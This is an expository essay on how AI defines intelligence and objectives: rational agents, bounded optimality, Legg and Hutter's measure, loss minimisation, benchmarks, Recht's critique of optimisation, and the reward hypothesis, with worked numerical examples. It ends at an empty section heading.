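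This definition became common in large part because it did not commit anyone to a mechanism. Logic, rules, probability and reflexes could all be ways of choosing well, so a logician and a roboticist like Brooks could disagree about how to build an agent and still agree on how to judge it. The definition was also precise enough to support proofs, and it covered uncertainty and trade-offs. Human behaviour was a vaguer target, since much of it is an accident of evolution. Later editions of the textbook point out that aeronautical engineers don't try to build machines that fly so much like pigeons that they fool other pigeons. However, this explanation comes largely from the definition's supporters, and the textbook itself helped the definition spread.

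In the fourth edition, 25 years later, Russell and Norvig called this approach the standard model and judged it "probably not the right model in the long run". It suits chess and route-finding, they wrote, but a self-driving car's objective is harder to specify. The goal of reaching the destination safely is incomplete because every journey carries some risk, and a car required to be strictly safe would never leave the garage. Someone has to decide how much risk to accept, and how much the car may annoy other drivers or shake up its passenger. Researchers who get this wrong in a laboratory can reset the system and try again, but a deployed system's mistakes have consequences.

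So a danger that had been a footnote in 1995 was part of the introduction in 2020. The remedy also changed, from choosing a better measure to building machines that pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those are. But Russell and Norvig conceded that almost all the technical material in the book still followed the standard model, because almost all AI research had.

### The best program for a given machine

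For most interesting tasks, nobody can build the ideal agent of the 1995 definition, because working out the best action takes time and the situation changes in the meantime. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, published the same year, Russell and Subramanian mention a chess program that is certain to find the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and so would lose on time. Having the program first work out when to stop calculating doesn't solve the problem, since that is often harder than finding the best action, as it was for Simon's house seller.

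Their solution was to look for the best program instead of the best action. A computer with finite memory can hold only a finite number of programs. For a machine with eight megabytes the number is 2 multiplied by itself about 67 million times, which is enormous, but at least one of those programs must do best on average. Russell and Subramanian called an agent that runs such a program bounded-optimal:

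best program = argmax over *l* in L(M) of V(*l*, M, E)

M is the machine, L(M) is the set of programs that can run on it, and E is the range of environments it may face, each with a probability. V is the expected utility of running program *l* on M in those environments, and "argmax" gives the *l* with the highest V. Perfect rationality also maximises expected utility, but over every conceivable way of behaving, including those that no program could produce in time.

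In one of the cases they analyse, each second of thought reduces the value of a decision by a fixed amount, as when a program chooses a route while a passenger waits in a taxi. The best program is then the one whose decisions are worth the most after subtracting this loss.

| Program | Value of the route it finds | Seconds on a slow machine | Net value | Seconds on a machine ten times faster | Net value |
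|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick rule | 80 | 2 | 78 | 0.2 | 79.8 |
| Short search | 93 | 10 | 83 | 1 | 92 |
| Full search | 100 | 60 | 40 | 6 | 94 |

On the slow machine, switching from the short search to the full one gains 7 points but loses 50. The short search is therefore the bounded-optimal program, even though it often misses the best route. On the faster machine, the full search is bounded-optimal. If the deadline is uncertain, as in a mail-sorting machine where the next letter's arrival time is unpredictable, it can be better to run a quick procedure first and then a slower one, so that some answer is always ready.

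Russell explained in 2017 why he had given up on defining the rational action for a limited machine. He said there is no answer to the question of what you should do when you can't calculate what you should do, but you can still ask how best to be set up for the decisions you are likely to face. By then many researchers were explaining apparent human irrationality in the same way, as the output of a good program on limited hardware. Russell noted that this works if you make enough assumptions. That is also a reason for caution, because almost any mistake can look like good design if you are free enough to choose the assumptions.

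Bounded optimality makes the target achievable in principle, but someone still has to find the program. Russell and Subramanian could do this for simple cases such as the mail sorter, but they had not found the best chess program for an eight-megabyte PC. Bounded optimality also doesn't change the objective, because the designer still sets the utility function from outside.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

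These definitions rate an agent at whatever job somebody has given it. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter wanted one scale for every possible agent. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then gave this a formula, and published a longer treatment in 2007:

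Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's intelligence.
- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
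- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

The weights favour simple environments, and Legg and Hutter defend this with an ordinary intelligence-test question. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, fits the same four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. People consider 10 the intelligent answer because it follows from the simplest rule that fits, so an agent that prefers simple rules should score well.

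The real sum has infinitely many terms, but suppose there are only three environments, each with an unrealistically short program. We can then compare a program that can only play chess with an agent that learns from experience.

| Environment | K | Weight | Chess program's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lever always pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Two levers pay in turn | 3 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
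| Chess | 5 | 1/32 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The chess program scores 0.025 + 0.0125 + 0.031 = 0.069, and the learner scores 0.2 + 0.075 + 0.006 = 0.281. Legg and Hutter likewise say that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, has a very low Υ because it is superb in one complex environment and poor in nearly all others.

The goals vary because each environment has its own rule for giving rewards. Two environments can have the same room and heater, with one rewarding the agent when the room is warm and the other when it is cold. The agent has to learn from its rewards which environment it is in. A thermostat set to 19 degrees would do well in some of these environments and badly in the rest. Υ therefore measures general ability, whereas Russell's definition concerns how well an agent's actions serve the objectives it has. This also allows Υ to rank machines that Russell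 thinks it is meaningless to compare, such as AlphaGo and a search engine. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that in a narrow sense the goal never changes, because the agent always tries to collect reward. The measure therefore depends on the assumption that a single number can express any goal.

### Objections and rival definitions

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and Legg and Hutter list this as a weakness. K(μ) therefore depends on the choice of computer, which they call the reference machine. If the reference machine had a built-in command for chess, chess might need only 1 bit and the lever games 5 and 6. The chess program in the example would then score about 0.505 and the learner about 0.134, reversing their order although neither agent has changed.

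Legg and Hutter reply that changing the machine alters the weights by at most a constant factor, because a fixed program can translate one machine's language into another's. They suggest using a simple reference machine, and expect the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents. But the constant factor can be very large, and in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any agent a computer can run, some reference machine brings its score as close as you like to the maximum. Requiring a simple machine would exclude rigged cases like the chess command, but the measure of simplicity would itself need justification.

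The formula also leaves out the time an agent takes to think. The highest possible score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that no computer can run, so the measure favors the ideal that bounded optimality was meant to replace. No computer can calculate Υ exactly either, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter propose replacing K with a substitute that accounts for running time as well as length, which would at least allow practical tests.

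In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by skill. He argued that developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a known task with enough data or built-in knowledge. He proposed defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, taking into account what a system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million, Chollet would call the first more intelligent.

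Υ partly accounts for this, since it counts reward from the first step and a slow learner loses some of that early reward. But it doesn't deduct for knowledge that the designers built in. In 1995 Russell and Norvig described a case that supports Chollet. If a clockmaker knew when the owner would fly to Australia and built in a time change for that day, the clock would do the right thing, but "the intelligence seems to belong to the clock's designer". Still, anyone who wants to know what a machine can do will care about its skill, wherever it came from. Chollet's own formula also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so it has the same reference machine problem.

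*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, returns to the human standard. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper scores AI on ten broad groups of mental abilities that psychologists have identified from human test results, including reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory, and gives each group equal weight. GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored 27%, and GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57%. Both models scored almost nothing for storing new long-term memories.

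Researchers can run these tests on a real system, which nobody can do with Υ, but the equal weights are a convention, like the choice of reference machine. Legg and Hutter had also argued in 2006 that tests designed for people are a poor guide to machines, because remembering digits and doing sums are hard for a person and trivial for a computer. A machine may reach its goals in a way no person would, for example by rereading an enormous transcript instead of remembering a conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues think such workarounds hide a real deficiency. If intelligence is the achievement of objectives, the workarounds are a deficiency only to the extent that they have drawbacks, such as extra time, expense or mistakes.

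## Why machine learning is built on objective functions

Almost everyone in machine learning uses a single number, the value of an objective function, to judge whether a change has improved a system. Like Wald's loss functions, this practice comes from statistics, and the standard way of training neural networks depends on it.

### Minimising an average

A good spam filter has a small expected loss on all the email it will ever receive. Statisticians call this expected loss the filter's risk. Nobody can calculate it, because nobody knows what email will arrive. Designers do have past emails with correct labels, so they pick the filter with the smallest average loss on those. This is empirical risk minimisation. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a textbook, define it as

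minimise (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over every f in F

F is the set of filters under consideration, xᵢ is one of the n emails, f(xᵢ) is the label that filter f gives it, and yᵢ is the correct label.

In an invented example, the designers of a spam filter have three genuine emails, with 0, 1 and 3 links, and two spam emails, with 2 and 6. They consider only filters that junk every email with at least a certain number of links.

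| Filter junks emails with | Mistakes | Average loss if every mistake costs 1 | Average loss if junking a genuine email costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more links | Junks two genuine emails | 0.4 | 4 |
| 2 or more | Junks one genuine email | 0.2 | 2 |
| 3 or more | Junks one genuine email, delivers one spam | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 4 or more | Delivers one spam | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Any number (never junks) | Delivers two spam | 0.4 | 0.4 |

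With equal costs two filters tie, and with unequal costs the designers should choose "4 or more".

A small average loss on old email doesn't guarantee a small one on new email. Hardt and Recht write the risk as the average loss on the examples plus a generalisation gap, which is the extra loss on new cases. A filter that memorised the two spam emails and delivered everything else would make no mistakes on the examples but would be useless on new email. A filter that never junks anything is also useless, even though it has almost no gap.

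Vapnik's 1991 paper *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* gives a limit on the gap between a filter's error rate on the examples and its true error rate. The limit depends on how flexible the set of filters is, measured by the largest number of examples that the set can label in every possible way. For the link-counting filters this number is 1, because none of them junks an email with one link and delivers an email with five. With 1,000 training emails, Vapnik's formula gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 11 percentage points above the rate on the examples. For a set with a flexibility of 100, the limit is 63 points, which is too loose to be much use. Modern neural networks are far more flexible than that and often do well on new data anyway, so this theory can't be the whole reason people trust the method.

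### Why backpropagation needs a loss

A neural network consists of units that multiply their inputs by adjustable weights, add up the results and pass them on. In 1957 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, which sorted images from 400 light sensors into two classes and changed its weights whenever it misclassified an image. The perceptron had only one layer of adjustable weights. Adding hidden units between input and output makes a network more capable, but the training examples don't specify what the hidden units should do.

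Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, solved this by combining all the network's errors into one number, half the sum of the squared differences between actual and desired outputs. Their procedure works backwards from the output to calculate, for each weight, how fast this number would change if the weight rose slightly.

Take an invented network that estimates how many minutes a bus needs to travel a given distance. It multiplies the distance by a weight w₁ = 2 to get the value of a hidden unit, then multiplies that by w₂ = 3 to get its estimate. For a distance of 1 kilometre, the hidden unit has the value 2 and the estimate is 6 minutes. The right answer is 5, so the loss is ½ × (6 − 5)² = 0.5. Working backwards:

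- The loss changes with the estimate at a rate of 6 − 5 = 1.
- It changes with w₂ at a rate of 1 × 2 = 2, because the hidden unit's value multiplies w₂.
- It changes with the hidden unit at a rate of 1 × 3 = 3, and so with w₁ at a rate of 3 × 1 = 3.

The procedure then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.05, w₂ becomes 3 − 0.05 × 2 = 2.9 and w₁ becomes 2 − 0.05 × 3 = 1.85. The new estimate is 5.365 minutes and the loss falls to about 0.07. Real networks also pass each unit's total through a nonlinear function, which adds one more factor to the products. A single backward pass computes the rate for every weight, even if there are millions.

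The loss has to be a single number because each weight can move in only one direction at a time. If raising a weight would improve one output and harm another, the sum of the two effects determines which way the weight moves. The loss also has to change smoothly. The number of wrong labels, which seems the natural objective for a spam filter, does not change smoothly, because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves every label as it was. The rate of change is then zero, so it gives no direction for moving the weight. Hardt and Recht note that minimising this number directly is intractable in general, even for simple linear rules. Designers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, chosen mostly by trial and error, and hope that the number of wrong labels falls with it.

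A designer who wants a useful email filter first settles for few errors on future email, then for few errors on past email, and finally for a low value of a smooth loss function on past email. Only this loss function directly shapes the filter during training.

In return, nobody has to design the hidden units. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on 100 of 104 facts about two family trees, one English and one Italian, such as "Colin has an aunt Jennifer". It got the other four right. Its hidden units learned to represent nationality, generation and branch of the family, although the input identified each person only by a separate unit. The method could in principle get stuck at a poor set of weights from which every small step increases the error, but Rumelhart and colleagues found this was rare. Researchers can also train networks without derivatives, by making random variations and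 keeping the best, but they still need a score to decide which is best.

### Separating the problem from the method

People can agree on an objective and still disagree about methods, just as they can with the textbook definition of a rational agent. Vapnik complained in 1991 that learning theory had many algorithms but no clear statement of what they were for. He wanted researchers to state the problem mathematically, then choose a general principle for solving it, and only then develop an algorithm.

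The test case was reading handwritten and printed digits from US mail. A five-layer network trained by plain empirical risk minimisation misread 5.1% of the 2,007 test digits, while people misread about 2.5%. Researchers reduced the network's error to 4.1% by adding a penalty on large weights to the objective, without changing the architecture.

The objective and the training method are less separate than this suggests. Researchers use smooth substitutes for the error count because the training method needs them, so the method has changed the problem. In some cases the objective also came later than the method. Rosenblatt's learning rule was already working when researchers recognised that it minimises a particular loss. Vapnik similarly shows that labelling a new example by a majority vote among its nearest neighbours minimises the error count in that neighbourhood. Machine learning looks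 so uniformly built on objectives partly because its theorists have become good at finding an objective for any method that works.

People can have an objective without optimising it. Jeremy Kun (2026), a programmer, works on compilers, which turn source code into instructions for a machine. Correctness, speed, memory use and power use are clear measures of success, but compilers don't search for the best overall program because programmers won't wait that long. Instead, they make a series of partial improvements, mostly by rules of thumb.

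### Using mathematics that already existed

Stating a learning problem as an optimisation problem lets researchers use theorems and algorithms that other fields have already developed. Reinforcement learning uses Bellman's equation, which came from operations research and control. The penalty on large weights has at least three names, "weight decay", "ℓ₂ regularisation" and "Tikhonov regularisation", depending on the field. Hardt and Recht call today's machine learning "surprisingly similar to pattern classification of the 1960s". According to Reboot, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky once mocked Recht's research as a revival of optimisation from the 1930s.

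Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, tells the history of these borrowed tools in *The Irrational Decision* (March 2026). He begins with the mathematicians of the 1940s who set out to design machines that could make decisions under uncertainty. In less than a decade, they developed information theory, linear programming, game theory and neural networks, according to the abstract of a SILO talk on the book. They settled on a definition of rationality under which "every decision is a statistical question of risk" (publisher's description, Ingram Academic).

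Recht's account suggests why this notion spread. Linear programming finds the best way to divide up limited resources when costs and limits are simple sums. George Dantzig, who devised the main method for it, had a team of human calculators spend 120 person-days solving one diet problem, which showed that the method worked and made a case for paying for digital computers. From the 1980s, engineers used optimisation to lay out microchips. Davies's review of the book, *everything is a nail, or at least it ought to be*, points out that optimisation needs a great deal of computing power and is also very good at designing faster computers. This loop made optimisation cheaper every year, unlike other ways of making decisions.

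This explains why researchers found it convenient to state problems as optimisation, but it gives much less reason to think that a given problem really has that form.

### Progress that everyone can measure

In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Hardt describes how researchers split their data into a training set and a test set, do whatever they like with the first, and rank their models on the second. The practice began in the late 1950s and took off in the late 1980s. *Pre-read*, a course note, reports that the linguist Mark Liberman traces it to a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which adopted it after language technology had lost its credibility. A common test let a sponsor compare rival teams without relying on their own claims. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how this aid to funding decisions became the dominant way of judging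 research, so that researchers now largely have to beat the best existing score to justify a new algorithm.

Machine learning researchers tuned their models for years against public test sets, which statisticians would have kept locked away because such tuning can inflate scores. *Do ImageNet classifiers generalize to ImageNet* tested whether this had made the results worthless, using new test sets for two popular image benchmarks, built by the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the drop erased about five years of progress. The paper attributes the drops to slightly harder images rather than to years of tuning, and improvements on the old tests carried over to the new ones.

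Hardt concludes that benchmarks are good at ranking models and bad at measuring how accurate they will be on other data. The best evidence is *ImageNot* (2024), a dataset of noisy web images designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. The main models of the ImageNet era, when trained on it from scratch, ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

Hardt argues that language models have made even rankings less reliable. They train on much of the internet, so one may beat another only because it saw more material resembling the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. Another problem arises when many tasks are combined into one ranking, because adding weak models can change which model leads. Suppose model A comes first, first and second on three tasks, and model B comes second, second and first. A has the better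 average rank, 1.33 against 1.67. Now add two weak models that do badly on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth there and its average rank becomes 2, so B leads, although neither A nor B has changed. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) points out that if raw scores are averaged instead, one bad result can give an otherwise good model a low average, so whoever picks the tasks influences which methods win.

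Models also become harder to grade once they are better than the people grading them. Researchers can use other models as judges, but Hardt notes that these favour their own answers. When the models being tested are at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would.

Benchmarks explain very well why the field judges its work by numbers, but only partly why it trains systems to optimize numerical objectives, since a team could build a system by any method and still test it on a benchmark.

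### Three successes

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. The network had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million examples. The correct category was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The competition ranked entries by this error rate, but the network was trained to minimise a different quantity, a smooth loss function.

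In 2015, DeepMind published results for an agent that learned 49 Atari video games from the screen and the score, using the same network design and settings for each. It reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. Its designers rewarded every gain in score with 1 and every loss with −1 instead of using the raw score, which made training more stable but gave the agent the same reward for a large bonus as for a small one. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to do a lot right before scoring anything, the agent scored zero.

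In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. Its designers trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it through games against versions of itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

Results like these drew people and money into deep learning, and in 2021 *Reward is enough*, a paper by DeepMind researchers, argued that maximising reward could account for intelligence in general. But the field had been minimising losses long before 2012. AlexNet's training method was essentially the one used to read zip codes around 1990, with far more data and much faster chips. Success is a good explanation of why the practice lasted and spread, but not of why anyone adopted it. It spread even to language models, which start by minimising a loss on predicting the next word. Each of the three tasks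 also came with a number that people already accepted as a measure of success: correct labels, game score, or wins.

### When optimisation suits a problem

Recht thinks optimisation works well within limits. In Kun's summary of the book, the measure of success must be unambiguous, measurable and stable over time. The people affected must agree that a mathematical solution is good enough for practical purposes, and someone must be able to express the problem as optimisation. Rushton, in *Reading Benjamin Recht's The Irrational Decision*, lists the book's more specific conditions for using machine learning to recognise patterns: a stable rule probably exists, nobody can program it directly, data and computing power are plentiful, and mistakes have minor consequences. Predicting a protein's structure from its chemical sequence meets all these conditions. The search for the cheapest diet failed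 because nobody had managed to write down what people want from food.

Even a clear objective can mislead the people it is meant to serve. In a review titled *The Irrational Decision by Recht* (2026), the machine learning researcher Cho observes that optimising an average gives a good result for a population, and each person then assumes the result is good for them. An email filter that is wrong about 1% of all email might be wrong about 20% of the email of one user in twenty and none of anyone else's.

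Recht also gives a reason to be careful when comparing people with machines. The psychologist Paul Meehl found that simple statistical formulas often predicted better than experienced clinicians. Recht replies that this holds where there are clear outcomes, good data and comparable past cases. In *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, Farrell infers from this that the tasks people can easily score are also the tasks machines can learn to do well, so a list of test results will tend to favour machines. This bias doesn't imply a permanent limit on what machines can do, because engineers keep finding ways to score tasks that once seemed too vague. Farrell accepts that nobody can tell in advance where the limit lies.

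Kun largely agrees with Recht about rationality but complains that computing is "a sideshow" in a book subtitled *How We Gave Computers the Power to Choose for Us*. Recht's examples of failure come mostly from medical statistics, behavioural economics and public policy, and Kun says that people could have made all those mistakes with pencil and paper. He also finds no evidence in the book connecting the computing enthusiasts of the 1960s with the officials and businesses that now invoke rationality to justify their decisions. This is a strong objection to the subtitle, but it doesn't weaken Recht's conditions, because a badly chosen objective is just as bad on paper. It also applies less to machine learning, where nobody could adjust a million weights by hand. Hedgecock's reservation, in *Messy people vs authoritarian systems*, is that Recht writes little about who owns the data and the systems.

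The condition that people agree on the objective is often the hardest to meet. Farrell gives the example of a town that can afford either a playground, which parents want, or a fire station, which would protect businesses. Recht says "we can't optimize a trade-off". Strictly, a computer can, once someone has decided how many points the playground and the fire station are each worth, but whoever sets those numbers has already made the choice.

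## Whether a single number can express a goal

A reinforcement learner gets its objective as one number at each step, called the reward. In 2004, Richard Sutton argued for the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of those numbers. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if this is true, and if intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as the AI pioneer John McCarthy put it, then solving reinforcement learning would solve AI.

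The hypothesis is trivially true if any function can count as a reward. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, note that whatever happens maximises a function that gives 1 to what actually happens and 0 to everything else. Nobody can write that function down in advance, so it is useless as an objective. The hypothesis is only interesting if it concerns rewards that a designer can specify beforehand.

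### From one reward to every ability

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that maximising almost any reward, in a rich enough environment, would produce all the abilities people associate with intelligence. This is bolder than the earlier claim by Sutton, a co-author, that rewards can express any goal.

"Reward is Enough" gives the example of a squirrel that acts to minimise its hunger. It has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other animals about them, so perception, planning, memory and social intelligence all serve one goal. The reward can be trivial. An agent that got 1 point for every round pebble it collected might learn about tides, persuade people to help, build quarrying tools and found a pebble-collecting company. The paper's main evidence is AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo with the same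 win-or-lose reward. It learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier Go researchers had treated as separate problems.

Part of this is close to a truism, since anything that succeeds in an environment where success requires language must have language. The more substantial claim is a further conjecture that agents learning by trial and error would acquire these abilities in practice. Silver and his co-authors do not guarantee how much experience that would take, and the Atari agent that scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge* shows that a reward does not help an agent that never encounters it. They also doubted that predicting text could produce the full range of linguistic ability. Language models have since gained a great deal of ability from prediction. This shows that reward is not the only route, but the paper did not claim that it was.

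### A task that no reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested Sutton's hypothesis mathematically in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They distinguished the task a designer has in mind from the reward that conveys it to the agent. A task could be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of sequences of events. The reward had to be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current situation and action. They proved that each kind of task includes some that no Markov reward can express.

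A small case is enough to show why. Suppose a program edits a two-page letter, one page at a time, and can use American spelling (a) or British spelling (b) on each. Either will do as long as the pages match. The program's choice on page 1 doesn't affect what it finds on page 2. If it chooses x on page 1 and y on page 2, its total reward is

r₁(x) + γr₂(y)

where γ is greater than 0. The task puts two demands on these numbers:

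- a-a must beat a-b. Page 1 contributes the same amount to both, so r₂(a) > r₂(b).
- b-b must beat b-a. Page 1 again contributes the same amount to both, so r₂(b) > r₂(a).

No reward satisfies both. Bigger penalties or a different discount factor don't help, because the reward for page 2 cannot depend on what the program did on page 1. Abel and colleagues give the example of an agent on a grid whose state records only its position. The agent may move in any direction, but it must always move in the same one.

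A designer who just wants a consistent letter can avoid this problem by rewarding British spelling on both pages, but that reward fails if a client sends a letter whose first page is already in American spelling. The 2021 paper similarly shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them.

To test whether such tasks are rare, the researchers drew random sets of acceptable policies, in batches of 200, in tiny worlds, most of which had four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and this became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. The results don't show how often designers run into the problem, because the tasks were generated at random and may not resemble what people want. Designers can check a particular task with the paper's efficient algorithm,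 which either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

### Letting the state remember

The letter becomes easy if the description of page 2 includes the spelling of page 1.

| Situation | Reward for American | Reward for British |
|---|---|---|
| Page 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Page 2, after American on page 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Page 2, after British on page 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both consistent letters now earn a reward, and both mixed letters earn nothing. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022) proposed a repair of this kind in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*. An earlier paper, *Rewarding Behaviors*, automates this kind of repair. The designer describes the behaviour to reward as a logical formula about past events, and an algorithm adds the necessary memory to the state.

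The repair saves the hypothesis by adding a condition. A single number can express the goal, but only if the description of the world already contains everything the goal depends on. Someone has to realise that the first page matters, and the program has to be able to keep track of it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* therefore treats the lack of a reward that expresses the goal as a sign that the state may omit something relevant.

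A goal can also require a lot of memory. For a twenty-page letter, the program needs to store only the spelling used on page 1 and whether any later page departed from it. But if every combination of twenty yes-or-no choices affected the goal differently, the state would have to distinguish more than a million situations, about as many as the classical algorithms can handle.

### The fifth axiom

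Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. They start with preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, every history has a utility, and the reward for each step can be the resulting change in utility. A reward that can depend on the entire history can therefore express any such preferences.

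For the reward to depend only on the latest step, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. In terms of utilities, it requires that putting the same experience t in front of two histories A and B multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor:

u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

The factor γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and can depend on t, but not on A or B. Suppose an evening at a concert is worth 10 and an evening at home is worth 4. If a long train journey before either evening has a factor of 0.5, it reduces the concert's advantage from 6 to 3. The journey must also halve the difference between any other two evenings.

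It takes one more step to get a reward out of this. Let B be the empty history, in which nothing further happens, and give it a utility of 0. Then

u(t then A) = u(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

This is a reward for t plus the discounted value of everything after it, as in Bellman's equation. The converse also holds, so preferences that break any of the five axioms have no such reward. Bowling and colleagues have published a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The theorem implies that the preferences determine the discount factor, so the engineer can't choose it.

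Because the factor can't be negative, an earlier experience can weaken or eliminate a later preference but can't reverse it. The letter breaks this rule, since the spelling on page 1 reverses the preference on page 2. Someone who prefers curry to pasta, except after eating curry for lunch, breaks it too. Taking turns and returning borrowed things are similar, because their value depends on what happened before. The factor also can't exceed 1, so an earlier experience can't make a later preference stronger. But skipping lunch strengthens the preference for dinner over no dinner.

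These preferences are not irrational. Someone who wants variety doesn't risk the repeated losses that someone who breaks Transitivity does. The fifth axiom is better understood as a test of whether each situation's description includes what matters, such as hunger or the previous meal.

### Several objectives at once

Silver and his co-authors had said that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replied that weighting can miss good compromises, and that an agent should receive a separate number for each objective.

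| Driving style | Speed | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 |
| Gentle | 0 | 10 |
| Moderate | 4 | 4 |

If the weights add up to 1, moderate driving always scores 4, while the better of the other two styles always scores at least 5. A taxi that maximizes a weighted sum will therefore never satisfy a passenger who wants at least 3 on both counts. A single number can still express this goal if it is each style's worse result, which is 4 for moderate driving and 0 for the others. But the worse of two totals is not a sum of rewards for individual steps, so the taxi would have to keep running totals of speed and comfort in its state. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives the exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express tasks of this kind.

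Vamplew and colleagues also point out that animals have separate drives for food, water, safety and company, and that the rate at which they trade one for another changes with circumstances. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, criticize the reward hypothesis too, but they concede that having many drives doesn't refute it. A fixed formula can combine the drives, and the state can record how hungry the animal is. They think the difficulty comes from drives that act as limits, such as keeping risk within a budget while gathering food.

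Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible while keeping its average daily risk of death at or below 2%.

| Plan | Food | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stay home | 0 | 0% |
| Forage nearby | 4 | 1% |
| Forage far away | 10 | 3% |

The animal prefers the nearby site because foraging at the distant one exceeds the risk limit. Now suppose it tosses a coin each morning and stays home on heads. It then averages 2 units of food at 0.5% risk with the nearby site, and 5 units at 1.5% with the distant one. Both plans are within the limit, so the animal now prefers the distant site. Adding the same chance of staying home to both plans has reversed its preference, which violates Independence.

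The animal does best by visiting each site half the time, which yields 7 units of food at a risk of exactly 2%. A single reward could subtract 3 units of food for each percentage point of risk. Both sites are then worth 1, so splitting visits equally is optimal, but so is going to the distant site every day at 3% risk. No reward can make the mixture better than both of its parts, because its expected reward is their average. How much this matters depends on whether limits on averages are sensible goals. An animal that dies at the distant site gets no benefit from yesterday's safe trip, but regulators do set such limits, for example on the average emissions of a carmaker's fleet.

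A strict priority causes a different problem. If safety comes first and speed only breaks ties, no finite exchange rate between them is correct, and the preference violates Continuity. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, identify a simple condition under which preferences need two numbers, with the second compared only when the first is equal. They show that the best policies then keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward, unlike in problems with limits on averages. But few people seem to want a strict priority in practice. Russell and Norvig's perfectly safe car never leaves its garage, and its owner would probably accept a very large but finite weight on risk instead.

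The practical case for separate numbers is stronger than the mathematical one because it holds even if one number could express the goal. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adopt a new trade-off without relearning from scratch, and its overseers can see which trade-off it made when something goes wrong. Vamplew and colleagues add that most engineers who build self-driving cars are not ethicists or lawyers. Separate numbers let other people decide how much delay to accept to avoid an injury.

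### Goals that don't rank everything

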